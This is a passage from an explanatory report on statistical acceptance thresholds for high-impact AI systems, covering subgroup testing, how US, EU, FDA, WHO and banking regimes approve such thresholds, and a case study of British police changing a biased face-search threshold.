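The corrections in the table also ignore overlap between subgroups. *ATHOS* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 221 subgroups, many of which shared patients. Holm's method required the most extreme subgroup's result to be 3.69 standard errors from no effect, compared with 1.96 for a single test. Methods that account for overlap can be less strict, such as the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws patients from the data to see how the results vary together. Westphal and Zapf compared corrections of both kinds for choosing among several diagnostic tests, rather than among subgroups. In small samples, Bonferroni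 and a method based on the normal distribution could produce more false positives than intended, whereas redrawing each patient's complete set of results kept false positives within the intended limit.

### Requiring every group to pass

The calculation changes if the tool must demonstrate at least 85% in every group to be approved. The main danger is then approving a tool that falls short in some group, but such a tool would pass that group's test at most 2.5% of the time. Adding tests of other groups can only make approval less likely, so evaluators do not need to correct the significance level for multiple tests. Westphal and Zapf make the same argument for studies in which both sensitivity and specificity must pass.

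However, requiring a tool to pass in every group makes a good tool more likely to fail. If its true sensitivity is 90% in each of 20 independent groups and each test has 80% power, its chance of passing all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Raising that chance to at least 80% requires 99% power in each test, which takes 782 people with the disease per group instead of 363.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a paper on online experiments, states the general rule that evaluators should adjust the significance level if one success is enough and the power if every test must succeed. A supplier that tests 20 groups and advertises whichever ones pass needs to adjust the significance level, because a single group passing by chance is enough for a claim.

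### Borrowing strength from other groups

When a group is small, evaluators can improve its estimate with data from other groups. A hierarchical model assumes that the groups' true sensitivities vary around a common average. It pulls each group's result towards that average, which statisticians call shrinkage. In a simple version,

estimate = average + [*V* ÷ (*V* + *E*)] × (the group's own result − average)

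where *V* is the variance of true sensitivity between groups and *E* is the variance that chance adds to this group's result. The smaller the group, the larger *E* is and the more the estimate depends on the other groups.

Suppose the average sensitivity is 90%, true sensitivities typically differ from it by three percentage points, and the tool finds 14 of 20 cases (70%) in one group. Then *V* is 9 and *E* is 90 × 10 ÷ 20 = 45, so the estimate is 90 − (9 ÷ 54) × 20, or 86.7%, which is above the 85% threshold. If the tool had found 140 of 200 cases, *E* would be 4.5 and the estimate would be 76.7%.

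In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) developed a more flexible method for evaluating models across combinations of traits. They used records of patients with diabetes to test a model that predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days. A test set of 5,000 patients included 620 women over 80, only six of whom were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race had fewer than 25 patients.

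The method predicts each group's result from race, age, sex and clinical facts such as earlier hospital visits, with an extra term for each combination of traits. A penalty shrinks these terms towards zero unless the data support them. Every group keeps its own result if there is no penalty, while a very large penalty gives all groups the same estimate. The researchers chose a penalty between these extremes by checking predictions on data they had held back.

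The researchers drew 20 test sets from about 74,000 hospital admissions and compared the estimates with the results for all the admissions. Structured regression was much more accurate than using each group's own data, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A 20% narrower interval is useful, but it is roughly what 56% more data would provide, equivalent to having data on nine Hispanic women over 80 instead of six.

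Herlihy and colleagues also tested the method on speech recognition. It moved the most extreme groups' estimated error rates towards the average, so the estimate for Black men, who had the highest error rate, was lower than their own data suggested. The main risk of shrinkage in a subgroup test is that the model may treat a real difference between groups as noise. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found a similar problem in school assessments. For Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, who numbered about two per state, borrowing heavily from other students' data made the intervals more reliable but increased the error of the estimates when those other students differed from them.

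Some methods also use unlabeled cases to estimate performance in each group. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) reports that adding these cases reduced the error in estimated performance 5.3-fold for groups defined by sex, 2.6-fold for race and 2.4-fold for age. The method estimates how likely the outcome is at each combination of model scores, then applies those probabilities to the scores in each group. If the same scores correspond to a different risk in one group, the method could miss the difference. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) warns that an earlier method of this kind can give very precise but biased results when its assumptions are wrong.

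A borrowed estimate can help evaluators decide where to collect more data, but it is weak evidence that a small group meets the threshold. Evaluators should therefore report each group's own count and interval next to any borrowed estimate.

### What to do when the result is "not shown"

People often mistake an inconclusive result for a pass. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between groups in the share of cases missed. Because the intervals were so wide, they attributed this to small samples rather than to equal performance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measured the effect of group size by adding the same gap of 0.15 to groups of different sizes. The test confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs with five people in the group and about 95% with 120.

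Anterior, a company that automates decisions on whether a health insurer will cover a treatment, audited its own system for differences between groups. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) counts a comparison as evidence of no meaningful difference only if its power is at least 80%, and otherwise treats the result as inconclusive.

The clinic could collect more cases, but this can take too long. If it examines 40 people with the disease on its older machine each year, it would need about nine years to reach 363 cases. Several clinics with the same machine could combine their data. They should set the final sample size in advance, because adding cases and testing again until the tool passes raises the chance of a false pass.

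The domain authority could also accept weaker proof. If it allowed a group exactly at the threshold a 10% chance of passing instead of 2.5%, the test would need 202 cases instead of 363. The authority would have to make that choice before seeing the results, and justify it by the harm that waiting would do.

Where neither is possible, the authority can restrict how the clinic uses the tool. For example, a radiologist could read every scan from the older machine without relying on the tool's flags. Excluding the group completely could mean finding fewer cases among its members, as it would have for women with extremely dense breasts in the MASAI trial.

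For groups that will always be too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends other evidence, such as how the system makes decisions, which inputs it uses and how a person's traits could affect them. For the older machine, engineers could check whether its images lose details that the model needs. If they do, the authority has a reason to restrict the tool without waiting for more missed cases.

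The default verdict also affects how much data suppliers collect. If the authority treats "not shown" as a pass, a supplier benefits from testing few people in a group, because a small sample gives a wide interval, which rarely falls entirely below the threshold. If the supplier must show a lower bound above the threshold, it benefits from testing more people. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness measures based on statistical tests partly because they encourage gathering more data. The authority should therefore normally withhold approval for a group whose result is "not shown", and give its reasons in writing when it makes an exception.

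## Who approves the threshold, and what does approval require?

Laws on high-impact AI rarely set a minimum performance threshold. Usually the company that sells a system, or the agency that wants to use it, proposes one. Fields differ in who must approve the proposal, what evidence the approver sees, how much the public can read, and who may change the threshold later.

### US federal agencies

The memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) makes each agency the judge of its own systems. Before it deploys a high-impact system, the agency must:

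1. test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
2. write an impact assessment that covers the expected benefit, the data, the costs and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights
3. have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review the assessment
4. get the signature of the official who accepts the remaining risk.

An agency that cannot see a supplier's model or data still has to test the system, for example by submitting its own cases and checking the outputs.

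The memorandum sets no minimum accuracy and no sample size, and its testing requirement doesn't mention separate results for subgroups. The assessment must compare the system's benefit with the agency's existing process, but it can use "specific metrics or qualitative analysis" to do so. An agency could therefore describe the benefit in words and never state how often the system is right.

The reviewer's comments must reach the official who signs, but the memorandum gives the reviewer no veto. It directs agencies to place the power to accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages them to choose someone accountable for the programme's results. That person knows the work well, but may also have a backlog to clear and a strong interest in seeing the system approved.

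After deployment, the agency must watch for changes in the system, its context and its data. It needs a plan to stop using the system if it "is not performing at an appropriate level" until the problem is fixed, and must abandon the system if the risk can't be reduced enough. The memorandum doesn't define an appropriate level, so this duty has little force unless the agency wrote down a minimum beforehand. Suppose a benefits agency records at approval that when its tool recommends stopping a payment, the claimant must be ineligible for that payment at least 95% of the time. If a later check finds that the figure is 88%, the agency has to act, whereas without the written minimum an official could decide that 88% is appropriate.

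An agency can use a high-impact system without meeting all the requirements in two cases. First, its Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Second, pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer certifies them. Agencies should still let people opt out of a pilot where possible.

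People affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested system has no legal claim under it.

### What agencies reported after the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, the lists of AI uses that agencies publish each year. More than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages risk.

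Reporters then asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table combines their findings, published in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, with two later FedScoop reports, *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) and *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

| Agency | What it reported |
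|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | One high-impact use, with every practice in place |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with the independent review unfinished |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement, and a records system no longer labelled high-impact |
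| Energy | Both deployed high-impact uses, two Microsoft Copilot products, relabelled as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security | No update until July |
| Justice | No update by August. In January, its FBI had completed none of the requirements for nine deployed high-impact uses |

Several agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI tools. Customs and Border Protection, part of Homeland Security, reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact and deleted the risk information it had already published. The memorandum requires agencies to publish a justification for each such decision, but FedScoop reports that the department gave none. Immigration and Customs Enforcement also deleted the risk information for a licence plate tool and moved it back to pilot status, although the department had listed it as operational since September 2025.

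Some changes went the other way, such as when the Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. Removing the high-impact label can also be correct. For example, a general office assistant such as Copilot may well not be the principal basis for any decision about a person.

Waivers have been very rare. FedScoop found one in use at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that the department does not consider high-impact. A waiver leaves the other requirements in force and is reviewed each year, whereas none of the requirements apply to a system that loses the high-impact label. An agency that wants less work therefore has little reason to ask for a waiver.

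According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies placed 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not to be". Many argued that the AI was not a principal basis for the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, objected that it is often hard to tell whether this is true when a system informs a person's decision. She suggested asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover minor tools, such as one that sorts documents for a caseworker.

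The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact AI uses. Its inspector general has called for better classification of such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, by the director of the Office of Personnel Management (Kupor, 2026), keeps most AI hiring tools out of the high-impact category. But an agency must treat a use as high-impact if officials approve the AI's outputs without reviewing the underlying record themselves, regardless of the written procedure. When agencies use AI to screen résumés, they should also check its accuracy by sampling, especially where a result would remove an applicant. The advice doesn't set a minimum accuracy either.

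An agency could test whether its officials review AI recommendations independently by asking them to review applications it has already decided, with deliberately wrong recommendations attached to some. If the officials accept most of the wrong recommendations, the AI's recommendations are in practice the decisions.

### What the public can see

The inventories show whether an agency tested a system, but not how well the system performed. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field an agency may have to fill in. Most of the fields for deployed high-impact uses are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has conducted testing, an impact assessment and an independent review. Agencies can describe the data used to train or evaluate the model in a free-text field. But there is no field for the performance measure, the minimum acceptable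 result or the actual result, so a fraud detector that finds 95% of cases can have the same entry as one that finds 60%.

This makes it hard to learn from systems that agencies drop. Immigration and Customs Enforcement recently retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings, a research institute, guessed in FedScoop that the tool had not helped as intended. Readers can't check her guess because the inventory doesn't show how accurate the score was or how accurate the agency needed it to be.

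OMB does not let agencies withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. It could apply the same principle to results by adding fields for the measure, the minimum and the lower bound achieved in each subgroup. Law enforcement agencies might object that publishing a miss rate helps people evade a system. They could withhold that rate and still publish, for instance, how often the system flags innocent people.

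### US medical devices

A company that wants to sell a medical device proposes performance criteria, and the FDA decides whether to accept them. In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a clinical justification of the criteria, which can come from the literature or earlier studies. The FDA judges the criteria differently depending on the device's route to market.

Most AI devices use the 510(k) route. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices in total. In a 510(k), the company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on the market. The older device doesn't have to use AI. This standard is relative, so small losses in performance can add up over several generations of devices, as they can with non-inferiority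 margins.

A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The FDA then creates a device type and can attach special controls, which are rules that every later device of that type must follow. The retinopathy detector IDx-DR came to market this way. The federal regulation for its device type requires clinical tests of sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals, but sets no minimum for any of them. The minimums that IDx-DR had to exceed applied only to its own trial. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, for which the company must supply its own clinical evidence.

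Monitoring after sale is a weaker part of the system. The FDA draft says manufacturers should have a monitoring plan, but the agency generally doesn't require one in a 510(k) submission unless the plan is a special control for that device type. In a De Novo decision, the FDA may make monitoring a special control. All manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but those reports are poorly suited to detecting a slow loss of sensitivity. If the software misses a patient's cancer, another doctor may find it two years later and have no reason to suspect the software. The draft also warns that users may not notice a change in performance when the process is highly automated or when different clinicians handle the follow-up.

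Groups disagree about whether the FDA needs new powers to deal with this. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress told the agency to assess its authority over the performance of AI devices after deployment and to identify any changes in the law it needs. Some groups want a new approach to monitoring, while others consider the existing powers flexible enough. The FDA has also considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review. An exemption would make monitoring more important, because the agency would not have checked the company's criteria before sale.

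The public sees more about FDA-reviewed devices than about the systems in the federal inventories. The FDA draft includes an example of a public summary with a "model card", a short standard description of an AI model and its performance. A company that significantly changes a device generally needs a new submission, unless the FDA authorised the change in advance.

All of this AI guidance is still in draft. The FDA issued it in January 2025, and Taylor reported in October 2026 that the agency aimed to finish it in fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. The final version will still consist of recommendations, and companies may justify a different approach.

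### The EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a written acceptance threshold. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must test it before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act does not explain what makes a threshold probabilistic. One sensible reading is a minimum and a confidence level, such as sensitivity of at least 85%, with a 2.5% chance of passing a tool whose sensitivity is exactly 85%.

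Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider's instructions must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for specific groups of people. A hospital or bank that buys a system should therefore receive figures it can check against its own results. Under Article 72, the provider must also have a plan for collecting and analysing performance data after sale.

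For most of the listed uses, including credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, no outside body approves the threshold. The provider carries out its own conformity assessment, declares that the system complies and keeps the documents for the authorities to inspect. An outside body must take part in the assessment of some biometric systems, and of products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment under other EU law.

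The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. In October 2025 they adopted measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. Until a provider has a standard to follow, it must work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means.

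In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month. Providers can use the extra time to collect enough cases from small subgroups.

### Tuberculosis screening and banking

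Unlike the American and European rules, the World Health Organization (WHO) has set numerical thresholds. In a 2014 document on the tuberculosis tests it wanted developers to produce, it set minimums of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for a test that decides who needs a confirmatory laboratory test. Evaluators have since used these figures to judge software that reads chest X-rays. In 2021, WHO recommended that such software could replace human readers when screening people aged 15 and over.

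The minimums are not legally binding, and a tool that just meets them creates a demanding workload. Among 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, such a tool finds 90 cases and wrongly flags 2,970 people. The programme must then run 34 laboratory tests for each case it finds.

WHO lets each country's programme choose its own threshold and has published a toolkit for doing so with local X-rays and laboratory results. The invented figures below show why a single threshold would not work everywhere.

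| Cut-off score | Site A: sensitivity and specificity | Site B: sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 91% and 74% | 84% and 85% |
| 50 | 95% and 62% | 91% and 76% |

Site A meets both minimums only at a threshold of 60, and site B only at 50. This could happen if more people at site A have scars from earlier tuberculosis, which raise the scores of people who are now healthy.

Banks have dealt with similar questions for longer because they used statistical models for lending well before modern AI. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get a model changed. It asked banks to have models validated by staff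 with some independence from the developers and users, to compare predictions with actual outcomes, and to review each model at least once a year, but it set no performance figures. The bank's board and senior managers were responsible, and government examiners could inspect the records.

This goes further than OMB's memorandum, which lets an official read the reviewer's comments and set them aside. But a bank's validators mainly protect the bank. A credit model that wrongly rejects good applicants from a small group costs the bank little, so a validator who looks only at losses may accept it.

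### The regimes compared

| | Who proposes the minimum | Who accepts it | Main evidence | What is public | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | The agency, if anyone | An official of the same agency | Testing, impact assessment, internal review | Whether testing took place, but no results | The agency |
| US medical devices | The manufacturer | FDA | Study with preset criteria, or comparison with an existing device | Summary of the submission | The manufacturer, with FDA review of significant changes |
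| EU AI Act | The provider | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | Tests against preset thresholds | Declared accuracy, in the instructions for users | The provider, with a new assessment after a substantial change |
| WHO, tuberculosis | WHO | National programmes | Independent evaluations and local data | The minimums | WHO for the minimum, programmes for the operating point |
| US banks, 2011 guidance | The bank's model developers or users | The bank's management, after independent validation | Validation and comparison with outcomes | Very little | The bank, under supervision |

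### Who should decide?

Critics often object that developers set the thresholds their own systems must meet. A supplier that knows its tool finds 87% of cases is unlikely to propose a minimum of 90%. Fixing the criteria before the final test doesn't prevent this, because the supplier already has a good idea of the result from development. The FDA can reject a weak proposal, but under the EU Act the provider of a credit scoring system faces no such check before sale. In a US agency, the same department can both propose and approve the threshold.

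Defenders of this flexibility reply that uses differ too much for fixed numbers, and the earlier screening example supports them. The tool did more good than harm in one town but not in another with less disease, yet a law requiring 85% sensitivity would approve it in both. Technology also changes. NIST tightened a limit on false matches, which might have taken a parliament years.

This is a reason not to set one threshold for every use, but it doesn't justify having no threshold or letting the supplier choose it. WHO was able to set a minimum because it defined the use narrowly, as choosing who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. A regulator could do the same for detecting collapsed lungs in emergency departments or identifying benefit claims to investigate.

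The harder dispute is over who should choose the threshold for each use. Technical experts know what a system can achieve and how large a test needs to be, but they have no special authority to decide how to weigh one harm against another. They often disagree about this, as the clinicians asked about ovarian tumours did.

Accountable officials can weigh the harms against the budget and the law, and the public knows whom to blame if they get it wrong. But they also answer for delays and costs, which is a weakness in this role. Several agencies' response to the April deadline is a reason for caution, because they changed a label or a deployment status instead of completing the safeguards.

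People affected by the decisions know about harms that officials may never see. A benefits agency may treat a wrongly stopped payment as an error it can correct in six weeks, but by then the claimant may have lost their home. OMB's memorandum requires an option for public feedback on high-impact uses "where appropriate", but the essay *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* argues that there is generally no public consultation. Even when consulted, affected people will not agree on one threshold. In disease screening, for example, people with the disease want few missed cases, while healthy people want few false alarms.

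Legislators have the best claim to settle such conflicts because voters can remove them. They are poorly placed to choose a sensitivity for each of thousands of systems, but they can decide which groups a test must cover, who may accept a threshold, and what that person must publish.

The most defensible arrangement divides the work. The domain authority should decide how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, after hearing from the people each error would harm. Evaluators can then turn that judgement into a minimum performance level for each subgroup and calculate how many cases the test needs. The supplier may object that the minimums are unrealistic, but should not approve them. The authority should publish the minimums before the test so that outsiders can check that nobody changed them afterwards.

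This would take more work than a signature, and small agencies could not do it for every tool. They could share the work by adopting a minimum that another agency has set for the same use, then testing with their own cases. Any later change to the minimum should go through the same steps as the original. A change to the operating point also needs a written reason, because a new cut-off can change who bears the errors, as a dispute over face searches by British police illustrates.

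## What happened when British police changed a face-search threshold?

In autumn 2024, British police leaders raised the minimum similarity score at which a face search reports a possible match. A test had found that the system suggested the wrong person more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The leaders reversed the change the following month because forces complained that searches were producing fewer leads.

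### How a face search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take when they detain someone. Officers can search them with an image of an unidentified suspect, such as a frame from a security camera. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test and the laboratory's own report describe the steps:

1. An algorithm made by the company Cognitec scores the similarity between the suspect's image and the custody photographs.
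2. It lists the best matches that score above a minimum, called the face-match threshold.
3. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer.
4. The investigator reviews the match and looks for other evidence before acting on it.

The face-match threshold is an operating point. Raising it makes the search miss more suspects whose photographs are in the database, while lowering it makes the search list more people who only look like the suspect. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, and a false candidate can bring an innocent person under investigation. *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, by Wilding and Milmo, reports that the database includes large numbers of people the police never charged with a crime.

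### What the laboratory found

The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. According to its report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), NPL photographed 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The images included custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures, and selfies. NPL then searched for the volunteers' faces among about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between women and men from three ethnic groups.

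In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. NPL used these searches to measure sensitivity, the share that found the right person. In another 3,914 searches, the database contained no other photograph of the volunteer, so any match was wrong. The share of these searches that returned a match is the false positive identification rate.

| Face-match threshold | Right person found | False positive identification rate |
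|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Press accounts give false positive identification rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. NPL's report confirms these figures only for a threshold of 0.8. At 0.9, no group had any false positives, although sensitivity varied.

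| Group | False positives at 0.8 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Women | 3.8% | 92.9% |
| Men | 1.5% | 90.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| Aged 12 to 20 | 3.3% | 90.1% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% | 92.1% |
| Aged 30 to 41 | 2.2% | 93.9% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% | 91.4% |

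The average for Black people combines very different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database wrongly returned a match about one time in ten. The rate for Black men was much lower, but at 0.9 the algorithm missed them more often than it missed any other group.

The ratios between groups are less certain than the rates for the worst-served groups. The false-positive rate for white people has a standard error as large as the rate itself, which suggests that a single volunteer produced all of that group's false positives. One more such volunteer could have roughly doubled the rate. The rate for Black women is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 15%.

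Rates in real searches will differ from those in NPL's test. The national database is about 100 times as large as NPL's, so a search has many more chances to find a lookalike at the same threshold. But Black women made up a sixth of NPL's custody photographs and only about 1% of arrests in the figures NPL cites. If they make up a similarly small share of the national database, a search for a Black woman will find fewer lookalikes than its size suggests.

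### Why police raised the threshold and lowered it again

The dates below come from *Police* (Jones, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament, and from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates UK forces. Wilding and Boffey reported on the documents for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

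| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | NPL shares draft findings of possible bias with the Home Office |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias |
| Autumn 2024 | The NPCC orders a higher threshold, then reverses the order the following month |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | NPL delivers its final report |
| December 2025 | The Home Office publishes an updated version |

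According to the NPCC documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", because the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Police and the Home Office argue that a match is only a lead, and that two people check it before anyone acts. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

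Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He said false matches also waste police time. DIGIT reports that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee police forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

The fall from 56% to 14% shows how many results police lost, but not how many of those results were right. It is consistent with two very different explanations, illustrated here with invented figures for 100 searches:

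| | Results before | Results after | Correct leads lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suspects are in the database | 15 right, 41 wrong | 14 right, 0 wrong | 1 |
| Most suspects are in the database, but their images are poor | 50 right, 6 wrong | 14 right, 0 wrong | 36 |

In the first case, the higher threshold mainly kept officers from investigating the wrong people. For this to be true, about half the searches for people not in the database would have to return false positives, which is possible at a low threshold. In the second case, police lost most of their good leads, because a blurred image of the right person can get a low score. The NPCC could have checked which case is closer to the truth by comparing how many searches in a sample led to a confirmed identification at each threshold.

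The public still does not know which threshold police use, because the Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the reporters. But the Home Office did say that, at the operational setting, the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of NPL's searches. Judging by NPL's results, the threshold is probably about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. The Home Office acknowledged that, at the operational setting, the algorithm wrongly lists people from some groups more often "in a limited set of circumstances".

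The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only shortly before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, although it was in regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### How well the human checks work

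NPL tested only the algorithm, so its results don't show how many false candidates the operators reject. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the safeguards. The inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises their findings, based on the Guardian's coverage.

Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. Others checked too little, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users searched with images that were blurred or showed several faces.

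These findings weaken the argument that human review made the lower threshold safe, and they make the absence of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that police did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. It also cites the inspectors' count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Even a small error rate after human review could therefore affect many people.

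### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it on the same images. At thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found the right person in every search and returned no false positives.

This result is much better, but it has limits. The test included only 60 Black women. None produced a false positive, but the 95% Wilson interval still allows for a rate of up to 6% among Black women under the same conditions. NPL's images were also mostly clear. If poor images push the scores of correct matches below 3052, police will again have to choose between losing leads and accepting more false candidates.

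Differences between groups reappeared outside the best range. At a threshold of 2010, the false positive identification rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. NPL did not find the differences by ethnicity and sex statistically significant, and under one of its criteria, a system is equitable if differences are not significant. A system tested on so few volunteers can meet that criterion despite a real gap.

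NPL's tests of live face recognition, which compares people passing a camera with a watchlist, also show that the threshold matters. ID Tech Wire reports that in NPL's 2023 test of an NEC algorithm, a significant imbalance affecting Black people appeared at thresholds of 0.58 and below, but not at 0.6. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences for a newer Corsight algorithm at thresholds of 55 and 63. Approval of any of these algorithms therefore needs to specify the permitted thresholds.

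The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the department will base the recommended settings on NPL's evidence and monitor the results. But it leaves the police to decide on later changes "as a matter of operational policy". They could therefore lower the new threshold as they did the old one. In December 2025, the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026. It now expects forces to be able to adopt the algorithm from 2027.

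### How the case compares with NIST's results

NIST, the US standards institute, regularly tests face recognition algorithms from many companies. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* cites NIST results that show clear improvements in later Cognitec versions, so old software may have caused some of the British problem.

Newer software has not removed the problem everywhere. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups remained in NIST's September 2026 results. According to a Federation of American Scientists article cited by CaraComp, the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high in one group, West African women over 65, as in another, men from Eastern Europe between 35 and 50.

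NIST's September results are for one-to-one comparisons, which check whether two photographs show the same person. A large ratio between two groups' false match rates may matter little in a single comparison if both rates are tiny, but a search makes millions of comparisons. If the false match rates across all 19 million custody photographs were 358 in 10 million for one group and one in 10 million for another, a search would produce about 680 false matches for someone in the first group and two for someone in the second. The actual numbers would be lower because real databases contain a mix of groups and police can raise the threshold. A limit for searches still needs to be based on tests that search a database of realistic size.

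### Who will set the limits under the new law?

The government announced its plans for new legislation on 4 November 2026. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it promises independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, a legal code of practice, and a new watchdog. The watchdog would advise on standards and could seek a court injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology.

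Neither this announcement nor the framework outlined in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) explicitly empowers anyone to set a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups. The government would write the code in consultation with the watchdog, which would monitor compliance and enforce standards. The code could contain numerical limits, but the government has not said it will. Requiring independent testing is not enough, because police continued to use the Cognitec algorithm after NPL had independently tested it.

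William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but raised the same gap. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) asks who will decide whether each use is effective and acceptable, and how national standards will emerge. Numerical limits are feasible in this field. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the rules for immigration officers include accuracy thresholds.

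### What limits for each group would have changed

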